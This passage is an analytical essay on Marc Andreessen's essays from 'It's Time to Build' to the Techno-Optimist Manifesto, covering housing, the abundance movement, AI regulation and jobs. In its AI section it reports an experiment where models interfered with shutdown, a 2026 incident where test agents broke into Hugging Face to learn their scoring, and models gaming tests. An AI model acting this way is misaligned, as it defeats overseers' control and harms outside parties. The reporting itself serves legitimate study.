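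Andreessen had asked Americans to demand more of their investors, so Thompson was holding him to his own words. In a 2021 interview with Noahpinion, Andreessen instead defended software as "a lever on the real world" and said the industry should lean into it as hard as possible rather than feel guilty about not building physical things. His examples included Lyft, which matches drivers with passengers, and Airbnb, which matches homeowners with guests. Making better use of existing cars and houses has some value, but the 2020 essay was about a shortage of houses.

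### Tanner Greer on lost habits

Most critics thought Andreessen had put too much weight on culture, but Tanner Greer, who writes the blog The Scholar's Stage, agreed with him. Greer normally looks for vested interests and bad incentives when capable people fail. In *On Cultures That Build*, he argued that the American failure was too broad to explain that way. The White House, federal agencies, states, cities, private companies and the media had all done badly, and a separate excuse for each became less convincing as the list grew.

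Greer compared 2020 with the influenza pandemic of 1918. Illinois set up an Influenza Commission of health officials, soldiers and the Red Cross, which met nearly every day during the worst of the outbreak. Pennsylvania created nineteen emergency districts and coordinated the work of many churches, businesses and civic groups. These bodies formed quickly and were temporary. Americans of that generation had founded towns, school boards and national associations, and they dealt with new problems by forming committees.

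Greer argued that their descendants learn to appeal to authority. Adults supervise children's games, teenagers collect awards to please admissions officers, and students protest until university administrators give in. People used to ask how to make something happen, and now they ask "how do we get management to take our side?" Greer thought the old habit could come back, but only slowly, and suggested that rich technologists start with political experiments in and around San Francisco. *Lessons from and limitations of the 19th century experience* quotes an earlier post in which Greer described self-government as a set of attitudes more than institutions, which is almost the reverse of Klein's position.

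The comparison proves less than Greer wanted, because he conceded that the committees of 1918 varied widely in how well they controlled the disease. They show that Americans organised, as he argued, but not that organising got better results. Boykis's home sewers also complicate his argument, since thousands of people had started making masks for hospitals without waiting for anyone's permission. They had the habit Greer thought was missing but lacked a supply of medical-grade material. His argument is also narrower than Andreessen's. He noted that many European countries had coped much better than the United States, so he was explaining an American failure rather than a Western one.

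### "Technology Saves the World"

In June 2021 Andreessen wrote in "Technology Saves the World" that the technology industry had answered the call he made in his essay. He cited vaccines, telemedicine, remote work, online schooling and the small businesses that had moved onto platforms such as Facebook and DoorDash. According to passages Ben Thompson quoted in Stratechery, he described the 2020 essay as a call "to our technology industry", but he had addressed it to the right, the left, governments, universities and the general public. Describing the audience more narrowly made it easier to claim success, because the technology industry had never been in charge of housing or masks.

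Thompson's cynical explanation was that if the industry's existing products had saved the country, then venture capitalists had been right all along and could carry on as before. His kinder explanation was that Andreessen had learnt something. By June 2021 the United States was almost completely open, while Taiwan, which Thompson had held up as a model a year earlier, was imposing lockdowns and waiting for American vaccines. Thompson concluded that people should not make grand pronouncements early in a crisis. That advice also applied in 2021. The virus had killed about 600,000 Americans when Andreessen declared that technology had helped save the world, and the total passed a million within a year.

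The two men agreed about remote work. Andreessen called it "a permanent civilizational shift" that might matter more than the internet, because people would no longer need to live near good jobs. Thompson saw it as the only practical way around the housing shortage. Only existing residents can vote on what a town may build, so he doubted that cities would ever reform themselves and preferred to let workers leave for places that wanted them.

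Remote work can ease the housing shortage only if the places people move to build more housing. Reason's *Marc Andreessen's High-Tech Fix for the Housing Crisis* pointed out in 2022 that house prices had risen massively in the cities that grew after the pandemic. Remote workers had shifted some of the shortage to those cities.

### The Atherton letter

Andreessen lives in Atherton, a town near Stanford University that was then America's most expensive postcode. California makes every city plan for new housing on an eight-year cycle. Atherton's target had risen from 93 homes to 348, and in June 2022 its planners published a draft that would allow townhouses, although the town's zoning had always favoured large single houses. The draft made room for few homes for an eight-year plan in the middle of Silicon Valley. *Tech titan wants more housing, just not in his neighborhood* (Mibach, 2022)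 reported 137 townhouses on nine properties, while *The Silicon Valley royalty that populates America's richest town* (Lodewick, 2022) counted only 58 units.

About a month after Andreessen's speech in Washington, he and his wife, Laura Arrillaga-Andreessen, sent the town an email headed "IMMENSELY AGAINST multifamily development!" They asked it to remove all the proposed zones immediately, and warned that the projects would "MASSIVELY decrease our home values", harm their quality of life and add noise and traffic. Jerusalem Demsas published the story in The Atlantic that August as "The Billionaire's Dilemma". Andreessen did not reply to requests for comment from Demsas or Lodewick.

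In Bloomberg Opinion's *Marc Andreessen's Housing NIMBYism Is Losing Ground* (2022), Virginia Postrel suggests that Andreessen's wife probably wrote the email, because the style is unlike his, although he signed it. Other residents who wrote to oppose the plan included senior executives from Netflix, Electronic Arts and SoFi, and the council received so many letters that it dropped the townhouses in July.

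The email weakens Andreessen's diagnosis that "the problem is desire". He sincerely wanted more housing in general, but he helped to prevent some when the drawbacks would have affected his own neighborhood. The email doesn't refute the essay's case for building, since San Francisco is short of homes whatever he thinks about his own street.

This can happen even when a project is worth building. Suppose, using invented figures, that 200 households near the site each expect to lose $20,000, a total of $4 million. The 137 families who would move into the townhouses would each gain $50,000 from living near their work, a total of $6.85 million. The gains are larger, but the 200 households vote in Atherton, while most of the 137 families live elsewhere and don't know they would have moved there. The project therefore loses if only the town's voters decide.

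The Andreessens cited their home values in objecting to the new housing. They did not argue that the plan singled out Atherton, an objection a homeowner could raise while consistently supporting new housing everywhere, much as someone can favour higher taxes without sending the government extra money. The economist Scott Sumner rejected a similar defence in advance at Econlib, where he wrote that Atherton could not claim to be a bad place for the new homes, because the richer an area is, the more the country gains from building there. *On Atherton's Property Values* compares the Andreessens, who objected to all the projects, with the basketball player Stephen Curry and his wife Ayesha, who had objected to one and asked for taller fencing.

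Demsas concluded that housing decisions should move from towns to the state, where officials answer to renters and commuters as well as homeowners. Postrel thought this was already happening, because California had begun to threaten cities with heavy fines for inadequate plans. She doubted Demsas's view that Atherton's objectors had won. The town's council now proposed to meet its target mostly with 280 small secondary homes on existing plots and 96 homes from dividing large plots, but Postrel pointed out that the state might not accept this plan.

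The state rejected two versions of Atherton's housing plan, and from 31 January 2023 the town risked penalties and a rule that lets developers ignore much of the local zoning. In October 2024 the council relented and allowed multi-family housing on eight sites, at ten homes to the acre. "We're doing this because we're required to," said council member Rick DeGolia, quoted in The Almanac's *Atherton approves newest housing element* (2024). After further revisions, the state certified the plan on 5 May 2025, according to the Town of Atherton's *Housing Element Update*.

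The outcome supports Klein more than Andreessen. Atherton's residents did not want townhouses any more in 2024 than they had in 2022. The change came from a state government that could overrule them, and it came through regulation, since California had to impose rules on the town before the town would relax its own. Permission does not guarantee construction, and an owner on one of the eight sites may never want to sell.

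In August 2022 Andreessen's firm, a16z, put $350 million into Flow, a company founded by Adam Neumann, who had been forced out of the office-rental firm WeWork. Andreessen wrote that cities were not building enough homes near jobs. But Reason concluded from the details then available that Flow would mainly manage existing apartments and try to give tenants a sense of community and ownership. That might make renting more pleasant, but it would not add many homes.

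### American Dynamism

The essay's clearest institutional successor is an investment programme at Andreessen's own firm, a16z. In January 2022 Katherine Boyle, a partner at the firm, published "Building American Dynamism", in which she argued that technology start-ups serving the national interest were the way out of stagnation. "American Dynamism" became the name of the programme, which covers aerospace, defence, public safety, education, housing, supply chains and manufacturing. a16z raised $600 million for it in 2024.

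The programme came close to Thompson's second suggestion from 2020 by backing companies that make physical things. The firm's holdings include Anduril, which makes military drones and other weapons, and Hadrian, which runs automated factories for aerospace parts. Andreessen had asked for highly automated factories "all throughout our country". But a16z kept the ordinary venture model, so it largely did not follow Thompson's third and most important suggestion. Defence suits that model better than housing does, because one government contract can be worth billions.

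The emphasis on defence was new. In the 2020 essay Andreessen mentioned war only to complain that the country could afford "endless wars in the Middle East". By 2022 his firm was treating weapons as a leading example of building. The programme also complicates the idea that the people around Andreessen simply want less government, because a defence start-up needs the government as a customer. These start-ups most often complain that the Pentagon buys too slowly and too often from the same large contractors.

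### From supply-side progressivism to *Abundance*

Klein meanwhile developed his reply into a programme for the left, which he called supply-side progressivism in a September 2021 New York Times column. He argued that Democrats had concentrated on helping people pay for things through subsidies, vouchers and insurance, and had neglected the supply of those things. If a city has 1,000 flats and 1,200 households that want one, giving every household $5,000 towards the rent leaves 200 of them without a flat and lets landlords charge the others more, unless someone builds more flats.

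Derek Thompson, a writer at The Atlantic, reached a similar conclusion in January 2022 and called for an "abundance agenda". (Ben Thompson, who made the argument in Stratechery, is not related to him.) Derek Thompson and Ezra Klein then wrote *Abundance*, which was published in March 2025 and topped the New York Times bestseller list. The book gave its name to a mainly centre-left movement that wants government to remove obstacles to housing, energy and infrastructure, and to build more itself.

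Klein's favourite example is California's high-speed railway. The state began studying it in the 1980s, and in 2008 voters approved money for a line that was supposed to cost $33 billion and open around 2020. By 2025 no trains were running. 99% Invisible's *Build, Interrupted* (2025) reports that the estimated cost had tripled and that the state had cut back construction to a section between Merced and Bakersfield, which would cost more than the original estimate for the whole line. Environmental reviews had gone on for more than a decade, alongside lawsuits and negotiations along the route.

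High-speed trains were on Andreessen's list in 2020, and Californians had voted for a high-speed railway and have spent a great deal of money on it. This separate evidence of what people wanted supports Klein's case much more strongly than the failed bills in Congress he cites. However, people who approved a $33 billion railway did not necessarily want one at three times the price.

The book resembles a left-wing version of Andreessen's essay because both complain about scarcity and use several of the same examples. Klein had also answered the essay directly in 2020. The essay gave him an occasion to make his case, but there is little sign that he got his argument from it. He took his main idea from Fukuyama, and the movement also grew out of years of local campaigning for more housing.

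Klein and Thompson also write for a different audience than Andreessen does. They say they have many disagreements with the right but chose to focus on "the pathologies of the broad left", as quoted in the Claremont Review of Books. They want a government that can finish its own projects, such as railways, whereas Andreessen had largely given up on the public sector by 2021. Much of the hostility to their book nonetheless came from the left. In *Abundance and the Left*, a podcast episode released six weeks after the book was published, Klein said this was more than they had expected. One of his guests was Zephyr Teachout, a law professor who campaigns against corporate power.

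### Abundance and AI rules

The case for building houses and railways does not settle what a government should do about AI. Klein objects to delays in projects whose benefits are well understood, but the developer of a new AI model may not know what it can do until someone tests it. Testing can therefore show whether the model is worth releasing.

Still, an opponent of AI regulation can find support in *Abundance*. Klein describes how sensible environmental safeguards became, over decades, a means of stopping almost anything, and an AI safety law could change in the same way. That risk is a good reason to consider who can sue under a law, how long a review may take, and whether one agency makes the decision. But Klein's remedy for vetocracy is a government that can act decisively, and a government that can approve a railway quickly could also quickly stop a dangerous product.

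Klein takes the dangers of AI seriously. In a New York Times column in March 2023, he wrote that people would have to adapt to the technology much faster or collectively decide to slow it down. In March 2025, the month *Abundance* appeared, he opened a podcast interview with Ben Buchanan, who had advised President Biden on AI, by saying that the country was not prepared for what was coming. The book is more hopeful. It begins with a picture of 2050 in which AI has helped to shorten the working week and society shares the profits, because the systems learnt from everybody's knowledge. That future depends on a good deal of government policy. Ben Thompson is closer to Andreessen, and said in Stratechery's 2023 *An Interview with Marc Andreessen about AI* that he generally agreed with Andreessen's view of the technology.

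Scott Wiener, a California state senator and one of the politicians most closely associated with the abundance movement, is the best evidence that a person can hold both positions. He has spent years writing laws that take away cities' power to block housing. In the autumn of 2025, Governor Gavin Newsom signed two of his bills within a fortnight. SB 79 allows taller apartment buildings near major public transport stops, over the objections of local governments. SB 53 requires developers of the largest AI models to publish their safety plans and report serious incidents to the state.

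Others who use the "abundance" label disagree with Wiener. The Abundance Institute, a free-market think tank with no connection to Klein and Thompson's book, supported a 2025 proposal in Congress to stop states from enforcing most of their AI laws, including laws like Wiener's, for ten years.

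## The June 2023 essay "Why AI Will Save the World"

OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, and by the following spring several leading AI researchers were publicly warning about the dangers of AI. In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that works on large-scale risks, published an open letter asking developers to stop training systems more powerful than OpenAI's GPT-4 for at least six months. On 30 May the Center for AI Safety, another non-profit, published a one-sentence statement that ranked the risk of extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, whose research helped make the technology possible, signed it, as did the chief executives of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic.

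Andreessen (2023) replied a week later with *Why AI Will Save the World*, an essay of almost 7,000 words on the website of his firm, a16z. He closed its list of proposals with "It's time to build", applying the phrase to AI policy for the first time.

Later that month, Andreessen told Ben Thompson of Stratechery that he wrote the essay because a "hysterical freakout" about AI had reached Washington and Brussels, and he felt he could not let demands for new laws go unanswered. He compared this to his frustration in 2020, when New York City's appeal for rain ponchos prompted him to write "It's Time to Build". He thus connected the two essays himself, although in 2020 he had complained that institutions failed to act and he now feared that they would regulate AI.

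Andreessen argues that intelligence improves almost everything people do, and that AI will give everyone more of it. Every child would have a tutor, every scientist a collaborator, and every doctor, artist and chief executive an assistant. The idea of the tutor comes from the 2020 essay, but software would now do the teaching. Andreessen was careless about the past, writing that intelligence had raised living standards about 10,000-fold in 4,000 years, which would turn $1 a day into $10,000 a day.

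Alan Jacobs, a literary scholar who annotated the essay, objected that Andreessen listed the achievements of human intelligence and left out the weapons. If AI makes people better at whatever they are trying to do, it will also help people with bad aims. Andreessen accepted this only near the end, after dismissing four other fears.

### Baptists and bootleggers

Andreessen asked who was making the warnings about AI before he answered any of them. He borrowed a model from the economist Bruce Yandle, who went to work in Washington in 1976 expecting to teach regulators some economics. In *Bootleggers and Baptists* (1983), Yandle recalled his surprise that many regulators already knew plenty of economics, and that some companies feared he would succeed in abolishing costly rules.

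Yandle therefore stopped assuming that regulators were making mistakes. He decided that they chose simple, uniform rules because such rules are easy to enforce and leave few decisions to get wrong. Companies and workers wanted protection from competition. His example was the laws that close bars and liquor stores on Sundays. Baptists support these laws for moral reasons, and bootleggers support them because drinkers then have nowhere else to buy. The Baptists give politicians a respectable public reason for the law.

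Andreessen changed the example to national Prohibition and gave it a gloomier ending, in which the bootleggers win and the Baptists are left wondering what went wrong. His AI Baptists sincerely believe that AI threatens humanity, while his bootleggers are chief executives who would earn more if regulation kept out start-ups and open-source developers. He had some reason for suspicion, because in May 2023 Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, had suggested to a Senate committee that the government license the most capable models. A $5 million licence would be trivial for a company with $10 billion in yearly revenue but would take half the revenue of one with $10 million.

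Yandle's model explains how a rule attracts support but cannot show whether the rule is worth having, as Andreessen almost admitted when he wrote that bootleggers exploit the Baptists "even when the Baptists are right". If they are right about extinction, a cartel of AI companies would be well worth accepting to prevent it. The model is more useful as a warning to look closely at who gains from the details of a law. In *Bootleggers and Baptists in Retrospect*, Yandle described his theory as "perhaps novel but crude".

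Andreessen's main evidence was the Dodd-Frank Act, which Congress passed in 2010 after the financial crisis. Reformers had wanted to break up the banks that were "too big to fail", he wrote, but the big banks took over the law and were now "much, much larger". They were larger in dollar terms. JPMorgan Chase's assets, for example, rose roughly 70%, from about $2.2 trillion at the end of 2008 to $3.7 trillion at the end of 2022. But the American economy grew slightly more over the same period, also without adjusting for inflation.

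Hardly any new banks opened in America in the years after 2010, which is better evidence for his view. But two Federal Reserve economists, Adams and Gramlich (2014), estimated in *Where Are All the New Banks?* that at least three quarters of the decline in new banks would have happened without any change in regulation, because interest rates were low and the economy was weak. Dodd-Frank may have protected the big banks somewhat, but it is a poor example of a law that bootleggers captured outright.

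### Is Andreessen a bootlegger?

Andreessen stretched the model further by counting salaried critics as bootleggers, writing that anyone who receives a salary or grant "to foster AI panic" is probably one. Yandle's bootleggers profit because a law shuts down their competitors, but university researchers don't make their living that way. Jacobs followed one of the links Andreessen gave as evidence and found a Stanford University project that had reported many benefits of AI as well as some dangers.

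If a salary can make someone a bootlegger, so can an investor's profits. Yandle pointed out that removing a rule also creates winners, since regulation relieves some people and burdens others. *Bootleggers & Baptists* (2018), a working paper from George Washington University, also applies his theory to deregulation and calls the phenomenon universal. In the campaign against AI rules, the Baptists would be people who sincerely expect AI to cure diseases, and the bootleggers would include a venture capital firm whose start-ups would have lower costs.

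Jacobs ended his annotations by objecting that Andreessen profits from AI's success but never asks whether this affects his judgement. Andreessen did close the essay by saying that he and his firm were "thrilled to back" as many AI engineers as they could. He was franker in the Stratechery interview, where he said that what he publishes also has to be acceptable to the people who rely on him, such as the companies he invests in.

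Other investors with similar interests disagreed with him. Point Nine, a venture capital firm that also backs AI start-ups, replied with *Savoring the AI Meal Without Being Eaten*. The firm shared his enthusiasm for AI tutors but thought he was wrong to dismiss the dangers, and it complained that he had psychoanalysed his opponents instead of answering them.

People's motives matter when readers have to take their word for something, such as what a company has seen in its own laboratory, but much less when readers can check the argument themselves. Andreessen agreed in principle, writing that it was not enough to "impugn their motives", but a few paragraphs later he compared people who worry about AI risk to an apocalypse cult. He also presented them as advocates of military strikes on data centres. This was fair to the writer Eliezer Yudkowsky, who had said that governments should be willing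 to destroy a rogue data centre by airstrike, but unfair to most of the others. The March letter had called for a six-month pause, and the May statement had not called for any particular policy.

### Goals without life

Andreessen called the idea that AI might decide to kill people a "category error", which means treating something as a kind of thing it is not. AI "doesn't have goals", he wrote, "because it's not alive", and it will no more come alive than a toaster will. In a better version of the argument, he told Stratechery that animals have a drive to dominate because they evolved by fighting to survive, whereas people build AI as a tool, so it has only "what we design into it".

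Andreessen is probably right that software will not inherit an animal's aggression. But his conclusion follows only if evolution alone can produce goals, which is false in the sense that matters for safety. A chess program is not alive and has no desires, yet it still beats its opponents by choosing moves that lead to checkmate and finding another attack when one is blocked.

Engineers also shape a language model's behaviour less directly than they design a toaster's heating element. They choose a score, such as how well the model predicts the next word or how often its code passes a test, and an automatic process adjusts billions of parameters to raise that score. Any behaviour that raises the score becomes more common, whether or not anyone intended it. A model that finds a way to fool the test can score as well as one that writes good code. Jacobs gave a simple example of unplanned behaviour,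 in which chatbots had made up court decisions and then insisted the decisions were real.

The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, in *Contra Marc Andreessen on AI* (2023), attacked the related claim that people control AI because they build and own it. He pointed out that the scientists who built the Chernobyl nuclear plant did not want a meltdown, and that AI could eventually be more powerful than any human. His other example, a leak from a Wuhan laboratory, relies on a disputed account of how the Covid-19 pandemic began, but his argument holds without it.

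Thompson asked Andreessen about a thought experiment, made famous by the philosopher Nick Bostrom, in which an AI with the goal of making paperclips turns everything into paperclips, including people. Andreessen thought the story contradicted itself, because a machine clever enough to do that would not be stupid enough to care only about paperclips. Bostrom's answer is the orthogonality thesis, which holds that almost any level of intelligence can go with almost any final goal. Intelligence helps a system reach its goals but does not by itself determine them.

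As Thompson noticed, Andreessen's own position separates intelligence from will, since he expects a machine with superhuman intelligence and no will. Andreessen replied that anyone could have a good moral discussion with a chatbot, and that this showed a clever AI would be able to tell right from wrong. But a system can reason well about morality without acting on its conclusions, just as many well-educated people have committed fraud.

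Later experiments count against the claim that AI has no goals. In *Shutdown resistance in reasoning models*, the non-profit Palisade Research (2025) gave AI models a series of mathematics problems and warned them partway through that the computer would soon shut down. In most runs, OpenAI's o3 model interfered with the shutdown so that it could go on working. Even when explicitly told to allow the shutdown, it interfered in 7 runs out of 100. The likely explanation, which doesn't require the model to fear death, is that training had rewarded it for finishing tasks, and it cannot finish them once it is switched off.

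A more serious case followed in July 2026. During a test of their hacking ability, OpenAI's agents (AI systems that can act on their own over many steps) broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models (OpenAI, 2026, *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report*). METR (2026), a non-profit AI evaluator, found in its *Brief independent investigation* that about 700 of some 1,200 supposedly isolated agents took part, and that the attack seemed aimed mainly at learning how the test was scored.

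The incident is hard to reconcile with the claim that AI has no goals. The agents were in a hacking exercise, so the general idea of breaking into something came from people, but OpenAI did not intend them to attack a real company. The agents pursued an aim together, though they were not alive and showed no sign of hatred. Whether the software "really" wanted anything makes little difference to a victim of such an attack.

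Extinction would require much more, because AI systems would need an aim that conflicted with human survival and enough ability to defeat every attempt to stop them. The agents appear to have been seeking information about a test, and the incident provides no evidence that they could have overpowered people determined to switch them off. It makes one part of the extinction argument more plausible but provides little evidence about the rest.

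### Can anyone test a claim about extinction?

Andreessen's complaint about evidence was stronger than his comparison of AI to a toaster. He asked what hypothesis people who feared extinction from AI were testing, what result would prove them wrong, and how anyone would know that danger was near. He told Stratechery that he had read Bostrom's *Superintelligence*, the book that did most to spread the fear, and had found no testable hypotheses or measurements in it. He had a point, because many of the warnings of 2023 included no date or threshold, and a forecast that fits every possible outcome doesn't help legislators.

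An experiment cannot settle the question directly, because if the believers were right, nobody would be left to record the result. Engineers study rare disasters by studying the steps that lead to them. To judge whether a new reactor design is safe, they measure how often pumps and valves fail and work out how likely it is that several will fail together. AI researchers can similarly test whether a model hides what it is doing or gets around its limits. Palisade's experiment was one such test, and the models could have passed it.

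Suppose a woman thinks there is a 1% chance that people will be unable to control advanced AI. She thinks a particular test has an 80% chance of catching agents breaking their limits if that happens, and a 10% chance if it doesn't. If the test catches them, her odds should rise from 1 to 99 to 8 to 99, which is a probability of about 7.5%. If the agents behave, her estimate should fall to about 0.2%. She cannot test extinction itself, but a result like this can still raise or lower her estimate.

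Andreessen's question about the danger zone also has a partial answer now. Anthropic (September 2023) and OpenAI (December 2023) published policies that list dangerous capabilities, such as help with making biological weapons, and require stronger safeguards once a model has them. The policies do not estimate the probability of extinction, and the percentages that researchers quote for it are still personal judgements.

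When Thompson asked Andreessen for a testable hypothesis behind his own view, Andreessen asked whether existing systems were seizing their computers and declaring themselves emperor of the earth. Few of the people he was criticising had expected the chatbots of 2023 to do that. Asked later what would change his mind, he said it would be an AI that "wakes up one day and starts to do incredibly devious things" of its own accord. He also imagined one that builds its own chip factories or hires a hitman to kill him. The Hugging Face incident arguably meets the first condition. The other two would make poor warnings, because an AI that could do either might already be very hard to stop.

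He also rejected the authority of the scientists who had signed the statement. He told Stratechery that inventors are often bad at predicting how their inventions will affect society, and gave the example of nuclear physicists who had campaigned against nuclear power. Thompson asked why the same objection did not apply to the inventor of a web browser. Andreessen answered that he was not forecasting doom and preferred to proceed humbly, one step at a time. Thompson replied that Andreessen seemed to recognise no such limits when describing the benefits. The essay does forecast a possible economic boom larger than any in history, and Andreessen offered no test of that forecast either.

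### Speech and alignment

People who worry that AI might harm society usually mean harms like false information, fraud and discrimination. Andreessen treated this fear as a dispute about censorship. As a member of Meta's board, he had watched social media companies come under pressure to remove more and more posts. He wrote that once a system for restricting speech exists, governments and activists will always demand more restrictions, and that their next target would be what AI is allowed to say. He conceded that every platform needs some restrictions and that no country permits all speech.

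Governments do try to influence what platforms publish, and they would be tempted to do the same with a handful of chatbots that answered most people's questions. But this argument is about a bad remedy, and the harm can be real even if the remedy is bad. Jacobs made this point with the Latin maxim *abusus non tollit usum*, which means that the abuse of something does not rule out its proper use, and he added that otherwise there could be no laws at all.

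Andreessen also got the history of the word "alignment" wrong. He wrote that people worried about offensive content had introduced it to replace "AI safety". But researchers worried about losing control of AI had been using it for years to mean making sure that an AI's goals match those of human beings, which is the sense Point Nine gives. The mistake let him treat a technical problem as a political one. Even a government with no interest in censorship would want a hospital's AI system to do what the doctors intended.

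In the same passage he predicted that AI would become "the control layer for everything in the world". This fits badly with his earlier claim that it is a computer program like any other. If AI is going to control everything, people have good reason to check how it behaves before they install it.

### Jobs

Andreessen uses standard economics to answer the worry about unemployment. When machines lower prices, customers have money left over, and spending it creates jobs elsewhere. The belief that every job a machine takes is lost for good assumes that there is a fixed amount of work to do, an error known as the "lump of labour" fallacy.

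Suppose 100 workers make 100 chairs a week, and a machine doubles what each worker can make, so the price halves. If customers now buy 300 chairs, the factory needs 150 workers. If they buy only 150, it needs 75, and 25 people have to find work in another industry. Judging by history, most such workers eventually do, though not always quickly or at the same wage.

Andreessen then considered an AI that could replace all human labour. He wrote that prices would fall almost to zero and entrepreneurs would hire people and AI to meet the new demand. If AI took those jobs too, "the cycle would repeat". Goods would get cheaper each time, but it is unclear why anyone would hire a person. Andreessen argued that wages follow what a worker adds to production. If a machine can do an hour of someone's work for $1, no employer will pay that person much more than $1 an hour. Very cheap goods might make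 up for a tiny wage, but land would not become cheap. His optimism therefore depends on there being enough work that people do better than machines, or that customers prefer people to do.

The best-known evidence so far comes from Stanford University. Using records from ADP, a large American payroll company, Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen found in *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (2025) that employment of 22- to 25-year-olds in the jobs most exposed to AI had fallen by 13% relative to other jobs. Their August 2026 update, *No Widespread Displacement*, found that employment in this group was 19% below that of its peers, but did not find the same damage across the whole workforce.

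Other economists have found almost no effect. Humlum and Vestergaard (2025), in *Large Language Models, Small Labor Market Effects*, linked surveys of 25,000 Danish workers in 11 exposed occupations to official records of their pay and hours. AI chatbots had no significant effect on pay or hours in any of the occupations. The two studies conflict less than they seem to, because the Danish one mainly measured people who already had jobs, while a company that uses AI to save labour may start by hiring fewer beginners. The Danish study also covered only the period up to 2024, before AI agents could do long tasks by themselves.

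Three years after the essay, there is no mass unemployment, and Andreessen's forecast has so far been more accurate than the most alarming ones. The Stanford figures are evidence against his stronger claim that technology "doesn't destroy jobs and never will", unless he meant only the total number of jobs. A stable total is little help to a 23-year-old who cannot get a first job as a programmer. Andreessen has not changed his mind. In Andreessen and Rogan's *Marc Andreessen on AI, California, and the Future of America* (2026), a podcast episode from May, he argued that AI is more a form of "cognitive augmentation" than a replacement for workers.

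### Inequality

On inequality, Andreessen argued that the owners of a technology get rich by selling it to as many people as possible. His example was Tesla, which began with an expensive sports car and used the profits to develop cheaper cars. He also pointed out that anyone could use advanced AI for free through Microsoft Bing and Google Bard. He concluded that customers receive most of the value of an invention and that Karl Marx was wrong to think the owners would take it all.

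Andreessen was right that customers gain a great deal. But the gap in wealth can widen even when everyone has a useful product, and in his own example Elon Musk became the richest man in the world. The argument also assumes strong competition, as Andreessen acknowledged, and competition may be weak if only a few companies can afford to train the best models. Andreessen also doesn't address people whose income falls because AI does their work, and free access to a chatbot would not replace that income.

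Andreessen blamed existing inequality on housing, education and health care, which he said had the most government interference and the least new technology. In 2020 his remedy for these sectors had been to build more homes, schools and hospitals, and by 2023 it was to use AI.

### Misuse

Andreessen accepted one fear, that AI would help bad people do bad things. He wrote that there was "no question" criminals, terrorists and hostile governments would use it. He rejected a ban, arguing that AI consists of mathematics and code, which anyone can learn from free courses, so only a totalitarian world government could suppress it. He proposed enforcing existing laws against hacking, theft, terrorism and biological weapons, and using AI to defend against all of them.

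His objection works against a ban on all AI, which few people had proposed. Anyone can copy code, but training a frontier model takes many thousands of specialised chips that only a few companies can make. Andreessen had contrasted AI with plutonium, but he told Stratechery that chips were in some ways like plutonium, because a government could try to restrict access to them. He doubted that such restrictions would hold China back forever. Still, a government that can keep track of chips can regulate the largest AI projects without monitoring every laptop.

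Existing laws mostly deter people who fear prison, so they would do little to deter a suicidal terrorist. Defence can also be slower than attack. Covid-19 vaccines were developed quickly, but they still arrived after the virus had killed about 300,000 Americans. Better AI might shorten that delay, and Andreessen was right to want more work on defence. Jacobs wondered who would pay for it, since cyberdefence and biological defence are usually jobs for the state. He suspected that Andreessen welcomed government as long as it bought things from companies like his and did not regulate them.

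### China and the five proposals

The last risk Andreessen discussed was the one he called the greatest, that China would dominate AI instead of the United States and its allies. He wrote that the Chinese Communist Party wanted to use AI to control its own population and planned to export that system. He proposed following Ronald Reagan's Cold War strategy, "We win, they lose", by having the West put AI into its economy and society as fast as possible.

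Patel replied that much of the harm from China getting there first would come from its probable neglect of alignment. This is doubtful, because an authoritarian government has its own reasons to want AI that obeys. But the essay has a problem whether or not Patel is right about China. The race is only a question of who wins as long as AI can have no goals of its own. If it can have unintended goals, two countries that hurry could both lose control of what they build.

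Andreessen's argument about the race with China is also in tension with his support for open-source AI, which China can download like anyone else. When Thompson raised this, Andreessen answered that Chinese spies had penetrated the American laboratories so thoroughly that Beijing was probably getting "nightly updates" already. That defends open source but weakens the argument about the race, because if China receives every American advance by the next morning, working faster in America also speeds up China. America could still win by putting the technology to use sooner, which would favour investment and rapid adoption, but his answer gives no reason to leave the laboratories unregulated and a good reason to make them improve their security.

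The essay bases five proposals on these arguments. Andreessen wanted large AI companies to build "as fast and aggressively as they can", but without government protection from competition. Start-ups should have the same freedom, and the state should neither obstruct nor help them. Open-source AI should face no regulatory barriers. Governments should work with companies to use AI for defence and against problems such as disease and malnutrition. Finally, the country should use the full power of its companies, scientists and government to make Western AI dominant everywhere, "including ultimately inside China itself".

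Andreessen wanted government to help defend against AI misuse and compete with China, so he was not asking for a small state. But he wanted it to stay out of decisions about what companies could develop. That leaves a gap in his plan for misuse, because the people running the defences would have no say over what developers release, including open-weight models that nobody can recall.

Andreessen follows the proposals with the line "It's time to build." In 2020 it was a demand that people build more. By June 2023 AI companies were already building as fast as they could get chips, so the line had become a request that governments let them continue.

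## The "Techno-Optimist Manifesto" of October 2023

In *The Techno-Optimist Manifesto*, Andreessen (2023) extended the argument of his essay on AI to technology as a whole. He posted it on the a16z website on 16 October 2023, four months after the essay. The manifesto is about 5,200 words long, mostly in paragraphs of one or two sentences, and the political scientist Henry Farrell counted 113 uses of "We believe". Andreessen calls his outlook techno-optimism, the view that technology is the main source of human welfare and that more of it solves most problems, including those it causes. He concludes that people have a duty to develop technology faster, above all AI.

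### From growth to a duty to accelerate

Andreessen starts from the belief that "everything good is downstream of growth", for which he gives no argument. He then argues that technology is the only lasting source of growth. The other two sources are a larger population and greater use of natural resources, but he writes that developed countries are losing population and that resources have physical and political limits.

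This is the best-supported part of the manifesto. Economists would add capital, meaning machines and buildings, to the list of sources of growth, but that strengthens Andreessen's argument. A worker's second computer adds less to output than the first, so a country cannot keep growing just by buying more equipment. The economist Robert Solow worked this out in the 1950s, and most economists since have agreed that lasting growth in output per person depends on better technology.

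But new technology comes from people. Andreessen himself argues that the world could easily reach 50 billion people and that a larger population produces more ideas. If so, a shrinking population would also slow technology down. AI could do the work of the missing scientists, which makes it far more important to his argument than the manifesto's short section on AI suggests. He was wrong, though, that the world's population "may already be shrinking", since it was growing by about 70 million people a year.

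Andreessen takes his case for markets from Friedrich Hayek, who argued that no central planner can know what millions of buyers and sellers know about their own needs and costs. Prices convey much of that knowledge. When copper becomes scarce, its price rises, and every manufacturer has a reason to use less of it without needing to know why it is scarce. This argument is strong against central planning, which hardly anyone in the American debate over AI had proposed, but weaker against safety rules, because a price reflects only the costs that the buyer or seller has to pay. If an AI product endangers people who are neither buying nor selling it, the price leaves out the risk to them.

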